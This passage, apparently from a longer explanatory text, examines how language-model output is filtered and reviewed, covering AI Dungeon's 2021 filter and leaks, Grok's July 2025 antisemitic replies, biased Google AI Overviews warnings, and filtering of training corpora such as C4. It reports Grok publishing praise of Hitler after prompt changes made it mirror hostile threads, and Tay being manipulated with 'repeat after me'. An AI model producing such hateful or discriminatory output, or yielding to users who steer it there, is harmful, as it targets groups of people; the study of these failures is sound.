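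Another design sends people the cases that the filter is most likely to get wrong, rather than those it rates as most offensive. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a second program to estimate whether a language model's verdict is correct, using the model's token probabilities and stated confidence. Doubtful verdicts go to a reviewer. In principle, a review is worthwhile when the probability of a mistake multiplied by its cost exceeds the cost of the review. If a mistake costs 100 times as much as a review, people should check every verdict with more than a 1% chance of being wrong. The model can also indicate whether evidence is missing or the policy is unclear, so that the operator can rewrite a vague rule.

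All of these designs leave some offensive text unread. In the example with a 2% share, the 200 offensive answers that the filter misses are published, however good the reviewers are. If the reviewers also overlook a tenth of the offensive answers they read, another 180 get through, making 380 in total. Equally careful reviewers who read everything would miss 200. Reading everything would therefore take an extra 259 hours and stop 180 more offensive answers, which is nearly an hour and a half of extra reading for each one stopped.

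The missed answers are unlikely to be random. Filters tend to miss insults that depend on context or coded words, and they will keep missing them. *IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on the slang of two extremist forums. One model took a phrase for the mass murder of women to mean emotional distress. It defined words from the misogynist forum fully correctly 44.7% of the time without seeing them in use, and 90.3% of the time with ten example posts. A filter that receives more context may therefore miss less.

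Reviewers can look for such gaps by reading a random sample of unflagged answers. In the example, about 0.2% of the unflagged answers are offensive. A sample of 1,000 takes just under three hours to read. It contains two offensive answers on average, with a 12% chance of containing none. One well-chosen example may reveal a coded insult and help improve the filter, but nearly all of that day's 200 missed answers will already have reached readers.

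## AI Dungeon: a filter and human reviewers imposed on private stories

Human review is harder to justify when the writer never meant anyone else to see the text. In April 2021, staff at Latitude, the company behind the text adventure game AI Dungeon, began reading private stories that a new filter had flagged, and many players were furious.

In AI Dungeon, a player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. The game had more than a million players within six weeks of its launch in late 2019, according to the Utah Business article *Latitude Games AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content*. By 2021 it ran on GPT-3, and players could publish their stories or keep them private.

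A safe mode was on by default. When players turned it off, the model often wrote sexual scenes, and the Utah Business reporter's story about a princess rescuing her kingdom soon became extremely graphic. Nick Walton, Latitude's chief executive, told the reporter in February 2021 that the company wanted to help players avoid material they disliked and had no intention of policing their stories.

### What OpenAI required

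Two months later, Latitude had to police them. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021), which draws on reporting by Wired, traces the dispute to a new monitoring system at OpenAI, which showed that some players were typing words that led the game to write sexual scenes involving children. OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately. Latitude's later account, *OpenAI and Filters*, says that the company learned players were publishing such stories and that it was the one to start the discussions with OpenAI.

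The difference matters because a company can check published stories without looking at private ones. Both accounts may be partly true, but the press reports from 2021 agree that OpenAI raised the problem.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said moderation decisions were sometimes difficult, "but not this one". Latitude agreed with the ban on sexual content involving children. It objected to having to choose, as it says OpenAI required, between building its own filter in a very short time and adopting OpenAI's. OpenAI's filter also blocked sex between adults and fantasy violence, which are common in adventure stories. Latitude believed OpenAI might cut off its access to its only language model if it did neither, so it rushed out its own filter.

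### Eight-year-old laptops

Latitude switched the filter on as a test on April 26, 2021, without telling players. Some began to receive the message "The AI doesn't know what to say". The next day Latitude explained that the filter was meant to detect sexual or suggestive content involving minors, including in fantasy. The company promised to keep allowing other adult material.

Techdirt describes the filter as a word list that applied to both the player's text and the language model's. Latitude mentions a "model" that flagged content in its post, so the filter may have been more elaborate, although the company later called it simple and poorly executed.

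TechSpot's *Machine learning text adventure AI Dungeon now censored* (2021) gives the best-known false positive, a player's line about turning on an 8-year-old laptop. A filter that looked for an age alongside a verb with a sexual meaning would flag this line. In Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, a player reports that the filter flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle just after a swear word. The player also says that in a story about a mother, the filter stopped the model from mentioning her children, even when she hugged them goodbye before work.

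Players also posted passages that the filter should have caught but missed. Screenshots from angry players show that the filter made both kinds of mistake, but they can't establish an error rate. Screen Rant (2021) still considered the measures necessary because the game had shown some players highly inappropriate content.

Even a fairly accurate filter would have annoyed many players, because each story gives it many chances to make a mistake. A security researcher analysed 188,000 stories from four days in April 2021, which contained 3.9 million player inputs, or about 21 per story. If a filter wrongly flags one input in 1,000, and its errors are independent, the share of stories that it interrupts is

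1 − 0.999^21 ≈ 2%

At one input in 100, the share rises to 19%. The lower rate would still produce nearly 1,000 false positives a day in this sample alone, and Latitude had only 20 employees to deal with them.

### When staff could read a private story

Latitude wrote in its post that it reviewed flagged content to improve the filter, enforce its rules and comply with the law. It later explained on its chat server that a reviewer would stop reading if a flag looked wrong, but if it looked right, might also check the player's other stories for signs of prohibited use.

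A reviewer has to read a passage to find out whether it breaks the rules, so every false positive that reached a reviewer exposed an innocent player's writing. Walton did not account for this when he told Vice that staff looked at stories only in the "very few cases" that broke the rules. Prohibited text was presumably rare, so most flagged passages could have been innocent even with a much better filter.

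Many of the stories were highly personal. The security researcher reports in *Leak in AI Dungeon made all stories publicly accessible* (2021) that 31.4% of the sampled stories contained explicit sexual words, and that 46.3% contained those or more ambiguous words. The researcher calls both figures minimums because the word list was incomplete. That is reasonable for the first figure, which is based only on words with no innocent use, but the second may include some harmless stories.

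Two players told Vice that they used explicit stories as a kind of therapy. One man explored fantasies that his wife did not share. The other player was dealing with experiences of childhood sexual assault. A filter for sexual content involving minors would probably flag that player's stories, and a reviewer might well take them for violations. The player compared the new policy to finding a hidden camera in the bedroom.

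Others worried about where the policy would lead. One wrote on the game's chat server that almost everybody might accept a ban on underage content, but that the company could keep extending its rules arbitrarily. OpenAI, the company's supplier, did extend its own rules seven months later, when it banned adult content altogether.

The strongest reason for human review was that Latitude also punished players. The first version of the filter banned some accounts automatically, and Latitude admits that some of those bans were mistakes. A person who read the story first could have prevented them. As long as flags led to bans, Latitude had to either read private writing or punish people based on an unreliable filter.

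The bans were even harder to defend because players had not always written the offending text. Players discovered unsafe material in the stories Latitude had used to fine-tune the model for the game. Latitude removed it and trained a new model, but then found that OpenAI's original model had also learned from unsafe text. The game could therefore add prohibited content to an innocent story, and Latitude says some players lost their accounts over passages the model had written.

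### Two leaks

The security researcher had obtained the stories through a flaw in the game's software. On April 18, 2021, the researcher found that anyone could download unpublished stories, at about 1,000 requests a minute, and told Latitude the next day. Latitude fixed the flaw, and the researcher reported having deleted the stories. Latitude says in *2021 API Vulnerability* that, to its knowledge, nobody else had used the flaw, and admits that it took too long to tell players. The researcher published the findings on April 28, two days after the filter appeared, so players learned at nearly the same time that staff could read their stories and that the researcher had already read some of them.

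The flaw would have existed without any human review, but the second leak came directly from people reading the text. On May 27, Latitude learned that someone had posted about 100 excerpts from players' stories on 4chan. Latitude's *Taskup Data Incident* traces them to a contractor for Taskup, a company used by a firm that OpenAI had hired to label text. The contractor was labeling examples for OpenAI's effort to detect sexual content involving children.

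Latitude says OpenAI had shared the stories without Latitude's knowledge or permission. The contractor also claimed to have information that could identify a player, possibly because the player had typed real names and places into a story. That information never became public, and OpenAI stopped sending samples to the labelling firm. Latitude again told its players late, which it blames on its lawyers' advice and on OpenAI's rule that OpenAI staff had to approve all communications.

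Latitude's assurances about its own reviewers could not have protected these players, because the text had passed through three other companies. Replacing reviewers with an automatic filter would not necessarily have kept the stories private either, since OpenAI also had people label customers' texts to train its filter. The texts most useful for training a filter are often the ones their authors would least like a stranger to read.

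### Filtering without readers or bans

Latitude stopped its staff from reviewing private stories in August 2021. That month it also reached a new agreement with OpenAI, according to Techdirt. When a player's text triggered OpenAI's filter, the game would send it to one of Latitude's own models, which were slower, instead of blocking it. This let OpenAI keep its strict standard for its own model without imposing it on the whole game.

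Latitude later replaced OpenAI as its main supplier and adopted what it calls the "Walls Approach". Latitude promises in *How does content moderation work?* that nothing a player writes in an unpublished single-player story will lead to a flag, suspension or ban. The filter checks only the model's replies. The game generates several possible replies and shows one that passes, or shows a message if none pass.

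Generating several replies per turn makes false positives much less noticeable. If the filter wrongly rejects 5% of harmless replies, a game that generates one reply will interrupt the player once in 20 turns. With three independent replies, the filter would wrongly reject all three only once in 8,000 turns. The actual improvement is smaller because replies to the same prompt tend to resemble one another. Extra replies also don't help a player whose whole subject resembles prohibited content.

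For other kinds of content, players can choose how much the game filters. At one stage Latitude sent the model's replies to an outside company, Hive, which scored them against a threshold the player had set. Latitude's *What are the AI Safety Settings?* describes a "Mature" level for adults that does not filter violent and other mature content. The filter for sexual content involving minors still applies at that level, and Latitude warns that this filter makes mistakes.

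The company now encrypts stories in storage but has to decrypt parts of them so that the model can continue the text. Privacy therefore still depends on how the model's supplier handles what it receives. Latitude's staff read private text only when a player asks for help or submits it as feedback, according to Latitude's *Does the team behind AI Dungeon read my unpublished content?*

AI Dungeon still offers human review to authors who want to publish a scenario, which is a starting point that other players can use. An automatic check gives each scenario an age rating, and an author who disagrees with the rating can ask for a person to review it. GPT-J's model card gives similar advice, recommending that a person curate or filter the model's outputs before they are released.

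The new policy suits private fiction much better than the old one. Without bans, a false positive only briefly annoys the player, and nobody needs to read the story to decide whether a punishment is fair. But Latitude has no direct way to learn how much prohibited text its filter misses, and players who want such text are unlikely to report it. The company could test the filter on stories written for the purpose, but these may differ from what players write.

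### Players who left for NovelAI

Angry players gave the game bad reviews, and its rating in Google's app store fell from a high of 4.8 to 2.6. Some players began looking for a replacement. Utah Business reported that the chat server of NovelAI, a new storytelling service, grew from nothing to more than 6,000 members in a few days, before there was anything to try.

NovelAI planned to use EleutherAI's GPT-Neo, which put it outside OpenAI's control. It opened to the public on June 15, 2021, with a version of GPT-Neo trained further for fiction, and added a model based on GPT-J the next day. These models had 2.7 billion and 6 billion parameters, while the full GPT-3, which AI Dungeon offered to paying players, had 175 billion. NovelAI's hosting company later reported that the service gained 40,000 users in three months.

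Nobody knows how many of them came from AI Dungeon, and even 40,000 is small compared with the game's million or more players. Still, some people evidently preferred a much weaker model to one whose operator might read their stories.

An unfiltered model is less of a risk in private fiction, where it can offend only the person who chose to use it. That argument does not apply to sexual content involving children, which OpenAI and Latitude prohibited even in private stories. OpenAI could enforce its ban by threatening to cut off Latitude's access, but EleutherAI had no such power over NovelAI.

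### Gemini and the disappearing answers

Writers made similar complaints in 2026 about AI Studio, Google's website for working with its Gemini models. A thread on Google's developer forum, *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*, had 322 replies by November 20. The user who started it complained in the title that the filter had begun to erase whole answers instead of stopping the model partway, as it had before. A novelist would therefore lose the acceptable part of a scene along with the part that triggered the filter.

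Contributors said that the filter blocked harmless fiction. One, a Russian speaker, used up the daily allowance of requests trying to work out why, and suspected that the filter was worse in Russian. A ghostwriter said the blocks were putting a business at risk.

Users can change the safety settings in AI Studio, but the settings seem to make little difference. A contributor quotes Logan Kilpatrick of Google as saying that they are part of "a very old set of safety filters" for early Gemini models and mostly no longer apply. Kilpatrick also said in the thread that he had asked his team to look into some error messages and that these should now be gone. Users replied that they had been asking about the filter.

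The thread is weak evidence of how often the filter makes mistakes, because satisfied users rarely post and readers cannot check most of the blocked passages. It is better evidence that Google explained the filter poorly, since users were still guessing at its rules after months of asking. Latitude made the same mistake when it launched its filter without notice, but it eventually apologised and let players choose a filter level that worked. One writer in the Google thread planned to pay for Grok, a rival chatbot, instead, while admitting that it was not as good.

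## Grok: a chatbot that publishes before anyone checks

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers in public on Musk's social network X, whereas most of AI Dungeon's stories reached only the player who had asked for them. When a user types "@grok" in a post, the model receives the thread and publishes a reply under Grok's name. As with the bots built on GPT-4chan, no person reads the reply before it is published. For most of a day in July 2025, its replies included antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler.

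### Sixteen hours in July

On July 4, Musk told X users that xAI had improved Grok "significantly", according to the Daily Dot. Around that holiday weekend, xAI also edited Grok's system prompt, the written instructions that the model receives before every conversation. The new version told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports. Fortune (2025) adds that the claims had to be substantiated. xAI makes this prompt public. Another change followed that outsiders could not see and that xAI calls unintended:

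| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| July 7, about 11 p.m. | A code update attaches a set of discarded instructions to Grok's prompt |
| July 8, morning | xAI notices offensive replies and begins to investigate |
| July 8, 3:13 p.m. | xAI switches Grok off on X |
| Night of July 11 | xAI apologises and explains the cause |

Many of Grok's offensive posts began with a probably fake account that used a Jewish surname. Grok replied with hostile generalisations about people with such surnames, and its replies got worse when users asked it to elaborate. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* describes Grok praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler" in a reply.

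xAI's statement does not give the number of offensive replies. For a rough idea of the total traffic, *Asking Grok* (2026) collected a random sample of 452,045 Grok replies from 83 days that spring, or about 5,400 a day. If July was no quieter, Grok published at least 3,600 replies of all kinds during the 16 hours.

xAI deleted offensive posts on July 8, after many people had seen and copied them. It also announced through Grok's account that it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts, which sounds like an output filter. But the longer statement a few days later doesn't mention one. In it, xAI says that it deleted the old instructions, tested Grok again on the threads that had set it off, and added monitoring and "pre-release processes". Those processes apply to new versions of the software. xAI explained how it would test changes to Grok, but not how it would check each reply.

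After the posts appeared, Poland complained to the European Commission about Grok's remarks on Polish politicians, and Turkey blocked some of Grok's content for insulting President Erdogan, according to Maginative.

### What made Grok write it

To find the cause, xAI removed parts of the prompt and compared the replies. Willison (2025) reproduces the three passages the company blamed. The first described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second was an instruction to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third was an instruction to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. xAI concluded that these passages made Grok reinforce leanings already present in a thread, including hate speech.

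The corpus made the replies possible, but it is a less convincing explanation for why they appeared on July 8. Czopek reports that Grok was trained partly on X posts and that its training probably contributed. A model trained on no Nazi propaganda could hardly have imitated it so readily. But xAI says the fault was independent of the underlying model, and that no other service using its models was affected.

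Users' posts alone can't explain the timing either, because X had plenty of extremist posts before that day. Musk said afterwards that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. This fits xAI's findings, because Grok's old instructions were to match those users' tone.

A New York Times test offers some outside evidence that instructions have this much influence. The newspaper asked Grok the same questions repeatedly while xAI edited its prompt. The Decoder reports that by July 11 the answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, though they still leaned left on topics such as abortion and discrimination. The test covered political opinions rather than abuse, so it supports only the general point that a few written lines can change a model's answers within days.

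xAI's account is probably incomplete. The Daily Dot mentions strange Grok replies dating back to July 5, two days before the update that xAI blamed. The public prompt may have contributed to those. After the incident xAI removed the permission to be politically incorrect from the prompt for Grok 3, the version then in use, according to The Decoder, but the prompt for its successor, Grok 4, contained a similar one. xAI also had an interest in blaming a stray piece of code rather than a policy it had chosen, and it published no figures from its ablations.

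Even so, the evidence best supports a combination of instructions and hostile threads as the cause. The text then reached the public because no working check stopped it. Praise of Hitler is explicit, so even a fairly crude output filter should catch much of it. Either xAI had no such filter on Grok's replies or the filter failed.

### Why post-training did not prevent it

A chatbot receives the system prompt, the thread and the user's question as one text, and all of it affects the reply. Post-training makes offensive replies rarer but doesn't delete what the model learned in pretraining. It also teaches the model to follow instructions, which conflicts with avoiding offensive replies when the instructions favour one.

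A calculation with invented numbers shows how the influences combine. Suppose that the odds of a hateful reply are normally 1 to 99,999, that a hateful thread multiplies them by 50, and that an instruction to copy the thread's tone multiplies them by 100. The thread alone would produce a hateful reply about once in 2,000 times, and the instruction alone about once in 1,000. Together they give

1 × 50 × 100 to 99,999

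or 5,000 to 99,999, which is a probability of almost 5%. In reality the two factors depend on each other, since copying the tone of a polite thread is harmless. Context alone can matter a great deal, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' tests of the post-trained Llama 3.1.

Grok's replies also become part of the context for later ones. A hostile reply stays in the thread, and the next time a user tags Grok, the model receives it as an example of the tone to copy. Earlier output also affected later replies through web search. According to an xAI explanation that Willison quotes, Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web, found the jokes about "MechaHitler" and gave that as its answer. xAI had deleted posts by then, but what other people had written about them was still online.

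Microsoft had a similar failure in March 2016 with Tay, a Twitter chatbot that it withdrew within a day because of racist and pro-Nazi posts. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack. Users had found that Tay would repeat a sentence if they told it to "repeat after me". Removing that function would have stopped the posts that users dictated, but some of Tay's offensive posts were not direct repetitions. Grok composed its own sentences, and xAI's instructions made it receptive to hostile users.

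### Safety warnings in Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews are short answers that a language model writes from web pages and that appear above the ordinary search results. In August 2026 a Reddit user noticed that searches about being alone with someone from certain groups produced warnings. Tangermann and Christian (2026) repeated the test for the news site Futurism in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*. Their search for "I'm alone with an African" returned advice to lock the door and call the emergency services if they felt unsafe, and a search about an Indian returned similar advice. A search about a Briton returned the suggestion of a cup of tea, according to Hajdari (2026) in *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian*.

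Other people soon got similar results. Mitra (2026), a search engine researcher, reports in *Reflections on Google’s AI Overview for “am alone with a muslim” query* a warning for "muslim" but none for "christian" or "hindu", and notes that others did get warnings for other religions. A French comedian filmed an answer about an Italian's charm and another that offered police numbers for an Algerian. Some answers didn't fit the pattern, such as one about a Haitian that said nationality made no difference.

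Mitra suggests that results vary by time, place and user, or that Google picks at random among several possible answers. Common Sense Media's *Google's AI Search is failing kids* describes a test in which the same history question brought materially different answers 43% of the time. A single pair of screenshots is therefore weak evidence of bias. But a researcher and several news outlets reproduced the warnings separately, so they were clearly not just a chance result for one user. It is unknown how often each group triggered a warning.

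Google replied on X on August 20 that the results "aren't what they should be" and that it was working on improvements. Islam Channel's *I am alone with a Muslim* quotes Google as adding that the inconsistent warnings "aren't unique to any one group". Drecksler's *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* (2026) reports that Google also told Futurism the word "alone" had triggered a safety flag. A search about someone from Virginia Beach supports this explanation, since it still produced the warning after the answers about nationalities had become neutral.

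However, the search about a Briton also contained the word "alone". The flag may explain why Google issued warnings, but not why the answer about a Briton mentioned tea and the one about an African did not. Chance could account for some of the difference, and stereotypes in the training text probably account for more. Hajdari reports that the French outlet Next tried similar prompts on the chatbots Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude. All three answered more favourably about Western nationalities than about several African ones, and presented Romani people as dangerous. Since three companies trained these models separately, a fault in Google's search software can't be the whole explanation.

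By August 26, HuffPost could no longer reproduce the original answers. Less than a month earlier, Google had faced a similar complaint that it answered people differently depending on whether they wanted only a white doctor or only a black one. That time it blamed the websites the answer came from, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026).

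These answers are harder to filter than Grok's. They contained no slurs, and advice to call the police if you feel unsafe is acceptable in most settings. A filter that checks only the answer is therefore unlikely to block it. One that also checks the search may detect that the user has reported no threat, but the unequal treatment becomes obvious only when someone compares answers about different groups.

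### Checking answers that appear within seconds

Google handles an estimated 14 billion searches a day, according to Common Sense Media's *Google Search*. Even if a tenth of them produced an AI Overview, checking each one for 20 seconds would take nearly a million full-time reviewers, so Google has to rely on automatic checks, tests before release and corrections afterwards.

A Google spokesperson told Gizmodo in 2024 that its automatic systems sometimes start generating an AI Overview but don't show it because it falls below a quality threshold. The user still gets ordinary search results, so wrongly blocking an Overview does little harm. Google can therefore set a much stricter threshold than would be practical for a chatbot whose only alternative is an error message.

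Corrections after publication tend to be narrow. When an investigation found misleading medical advice in January 2026, Google removed AI Overviews for particular phrases about liver tests but did not change other health searches, according to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026). In a reply to AARP's *Your Guide to the New Google Search Results*, Google said that with billions of queries a day "there are bound to be some oddities", and that it uses them to improve its systems. That is true of rare and unpredictable errors, but it is a poor excuse for unequal answers about nationality, because a developer can look for those in advance.

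Such a test is simple. A program can insert 100 nationalities into the same sentence, run each search 50 times from one place, and count how many answers mention the police. It can compare the 5,000 answers without anyone reading them all. If Google's model warned about one nationality in 5 searches out of 50 and about another in 25, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The method's weakness is that someone has to think of a sentence like "I'm alone with" before the test, which is harder than it seems in hindsight.

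Grok's case is different because its traffic is far smaller. At 5,400 replies a day, an output filter that held back 5% would leave reviewers 270 to read, which would take about an hour and a half. Even at ten times the traffic, the review would take only 15 hours a day. xAI would need staff on call at night, and some users would wait longer for a reply, but these drawbacks seem small when the company is publishing text to strangers under its own name.

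The filter would have to handle material that is offensive only in some settings. In one exchange from *@GrokSet* (2026), a collection of Grok's public exchanges, a user asks whether a translation of a Hitler speech is accurate, and Grok replies that it matches Hitler's known views. A word list would block this reply along with praise of Hitler. *Asking Grok* notes that some users also ask Grok to "roast" them, meaning to insult them for fun. A human reviewer could tell most of these roasts from real abuse.

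A filter can also work as an alarm. Suppose that it normally flags 1 reply in 1,000 and that a bad update raises this to 1 in 50. With 225 replies an hour, the expected number of flags, m, rises from 0.225 to 4.5 an hour. If flags are independent, the chance of at least four in an hour is

1 − e^(−m) (1 + m + m²/2 + m³/6)

With m = 4.5 this is 66%, so an alarm set at four flags would probably go off in the first hour. The chance of it going off by the end of the second hour would be 88%. In normal operation it would go off by mistake about once every 15 months. Real flags cluster in heated threads, so false alarms would be more common than that, but an operator could reduce them by counting each thread once.

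xAI noticed Grok's offensive replies in the morning and switched it off at 3:13 p.m., at least three hours later. An alarm that automatically stopped Grok until a person had reviewed the flagged replies would have removed that delay. It would also have blocked thousands of harmless replies, and trolls could have triggered it on purpose.

xAI's tests before release could have caught the fault too, if they had covered the right text. The company says that it tests each new model and then the whole system, including the system prompt, with typical X users in mind. But the discarded instructions entered through a separate piece of code. A test of the intended prompt would not have included them. The safer method is to record the full text that the model actually receives and to repeat the tests whenever any part of it changes, however minor the update looks.

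## C4 and the 4chan experiment: removing offensive text before training, or adding it

A developer can change the text a model learns from instead of checking what it writes. EleutherAI left the offensive text in the Pile, but when Google's researchers built C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, they deleted every page that contained a word from a fixed list. Other researchers have since measured how this kind of filtering affects a model, and one group instead added abusive posts from 4chan to the training text.

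### How C4's word list worked

C4 was made by filtering the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl with a series of simple rules. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) describes the main ones. They removed lines with fewer than three words or no closing punctuation mark, pages with fewer than five sentences, and pages that were probably not in English. They also removed any page containing a word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words".

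The list was originally meant to keep bad words out of a search engine's automatic suggestions. A mistake there does almost no harm, because the search engine can suggest something else. In C4, one match deletes the whole page. The list contains the word "sex" as well as slurs and pornographic terms, so a page is deleted if it mentions sex education even once.

Dodge and colleagues published the corpus in three versions:

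| Version | Pages | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English pages without cleaning | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| All rules except the word list | 395 million | 198 billion |
| All rules | 365 million | 156 billion |

The list removed 30 million pages, or 7.6%, but those pages held 21% of the tokens. Deleted pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and surviving pages about 430. At least part of this difference arises because one listed word is enough to delete a page, whether it is a long interview or a page of abuse, and longer pages are more likely to contain one. If each word has a chance q of being on the list, a page of n words survives with probability (1 − q)^n. With an illustrative q of 1 in 10,000, the list would delete 4% of 400-word pages, 13% of 1,400-word pages, and practically every full-length novel.

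### What the list removed

Dodge and colleagues examined 100,000 of the deleted pages, using a program to sort them by vocabulary into 50 groups. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were mainly sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. Some of the remaining 69% may still have been offensive, since a page about politics can be full of abuse, but much of it was evidently not what the list was meant to remove.

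Mentions of sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than mentions of any other identity. The researchers read a sample of 50 deleted pages that mentioned lesbians or gay people. They judged 22% of the pages with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual, and several were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the pages they read were therefore the kind the list was meant to remove, though 50 pages give only a rough estimate.

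The differences between dialects were larger. Dodge and colleagues estimated each page's dialect with a statistical model built from 60 million tweets and US census data. The list removed 42% of pages in African-American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in white-aligned English.

These percentages may overstate the effect of dialect. The statistical model infers dialect from vocabulary, so if it links certain swear words with African-American English, pages containing those words will be classed as African-American English and also match the list. The list is also not the main reason C4 has so little African-American English. About 0.07% of the finished corpus, or some 256,000 pages, is in that dialect. If the list removed 42% of such pages, there were about 440,000 before it was applied, which was still only 0.11% of the corpus.

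The list also missed prejudice expressed without a banned word. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally charged words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". A question-answering model pretrained on C4 had a similar bias when asked, for instance, which of two women was a bad driver. Dodge and colleagues point out that this correlation doesn't prove the corpus caused the bias. They recommend against using word lists on web corpora at all.

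### Eight kinds of corpus filter

Word lists are one of several methods. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, read 55 technical reports on English language models, the latest from about the end of 2024, and sorted the filters into eight kinds:

| Kind of filter | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted sources | The developer uses only sources such as Wikipedia and books | BERT |
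| Recommended pages | Collection starts from pages that people have endorsed, such as popular Reddit links | GPT-3 |
| Quality classifier | A program keeps pages that resemble good writing | GPT-3, Gopher |
| Toxicity classifier | A program deletes text that it rates as toxic | OLMo, Qwen |
| Rules | A program deletes text that matches a word list or similar rule | T5 (C4) |
| Blocked addresses | A program skips listed websites | Falcon |
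| Human involvement | People choose sources or label examples | BLOOM |
| Safety policy | The developer applies its own policy | Gemini |

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes how Falcon's developers filtered web pages by address. They blocked 4.6 million websites and scored each address for suspicious words, weighted by severity. This check takes little computation because it runs before the program processes the page. It can keep a medical article that mentions sex, but it misses abuse on an ordinary site with an innocuous address.

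Stranisci and Hardmeier found that developers had become less open about their filters. The earliest reports they read did not address the issue. After researchers drew attention to it around 2021, several developers described their methods in detail or published the filtered data. Later reports tend to be vague. Google's report on Gemini mentions "safety filtering to remove harmful content based on our policies". Reports on ten models or model families, including GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, do not describe such filtering.

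Silence does not prove that a developer used no filter, but it does prevent outsiders from checking what a filter removed.

To see whom the filters affect, Stranisci and Hardmeier took five samples of about 103,000 pages each from Common Crawl. They picked out sentences naming people whose gender and origin they could look up in Wikidata, a public database, and ran seven filters on those sentences. They use "post-colonial" to describe people from former colonies and minorities such as African Americans.

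| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| List of hate terms | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| OLMo's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Quality (similar to Wikipedia) | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
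| Quality (similar to OpenWebText) | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

C4's list removed 4.2% of the sentences naming Western women and 2.3% of those naming Western men. Part of that gap comes from pornography, since pornographic actor was the most common occupation among Western women in the sentences that the word lists and classifiers removed. A developer may well want to remove such text. But the lists also caused clear errors. One of the five most frequent matches on C4's list is a vulgar word that is also a short form of Richard, so the list probably removed some sentences because of a man's name. The phrase "married to" was among the five most frequent matches on the list of hate terms.

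The quality filters deleted far more text but did not make the remaining text cleaner. The filter based on Wikipedia removed 15% of all sentences but only about a tenth of the sentences that the word lists and toxicity classifiers had flagged. The one based on OpenWebText removed 45% of all sentences and 31% of the flagged ones. The share of flagged sentences in the remaining text therefore rose by about 6% with the Wikipedia filter and 26% with the OpenWebText filter.

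### What filtering does to a model

Longpre and colleagues directly tested how filtering a corpus changes a model's output, which none of these counts show. The test was part of a study for which they pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each. They started from a version of C4 made without the word-list filter, removed documents that scored above various Perspective thresholds, and trained a new model each time on what was left. They also tested C4's word list and an inverse filter, which removes the least toxic documents.

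The table gives percentage changes from the model trained on unfiltered C4. "Toxic output" combines results from RealToxicityPrompts and from prompts about gender, race and religion. "Recognition" is how well the model identified toxic text after further training for that task.

| Filter | Corpus kept | Toxic output | Recognition | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.9 | 95% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
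| Threshold 0.7 | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Threshold 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |
| C4's word list | 79% | −25.6 | −1.8 | – |
| Inverse filter | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |

The strictest filter halved toxic output but also made the model worse at recognizing toxic text. The recognition score fell slightly on ToxiGen, from 91.1 to 90.2, and much more on the hardest collection of hate speech, from 84.2 to 75.6. A developer who wants to build an abuse detector should therefore avoid a strictly filtered model, and Longpre and colleagues recommend the inverse filter for that purpose.

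The word list discarded more text than the classifier for about the same reduction in toxic output. On C4, the list discarded 21% of the text, while the classifier at a threshold of 0.7 discarded 14%. On the Pile, the list discarded 29%, while the classifier at a threshold of 0.5 discarded 19%. Perspective also scored the models' output, which gives a filter based on Perspective some advantage, but the list's known errors make the result plausible.

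Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that question answering might have worsened only because there was less training text. But removing text does not always make it worse. Question answering improved by 2.5% when they removed the 9% of C4 that a quality classifier rated lowest.

The quality filters had the opposite effect, raising toxic output by 7% to 11%. One possible reason is that quality filters can leave data with a larger share of harmful text, as Stranisci and Hardmeier's counts showed. Another may be that the quality classifier rated books highly, although books in the Pile had more profanity and sexual content than other sources. This fits the poor results of GPT-1, which was also trained on books.

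The rise may be smaller than it looks. Removing the highest-quality pages also raised toxic output, by 9.7%, which a simple link between quality and toxicity can't explain. Longpre and colleagues report two slightly different sets of results for unfiltered C4, and the largest rise is 11% measured against one set but about 6% against the other. The reductions from the toxicity filters are much too large for such differences to matter.

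### Adding 4chan on purpose

Longpre and colleagues measured toxic output before any post-training, but most people now use models that have had some. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore compared models after post-training and found, surprisingly, that the least offensive one had been trained on a corpus that included some 4chan text.

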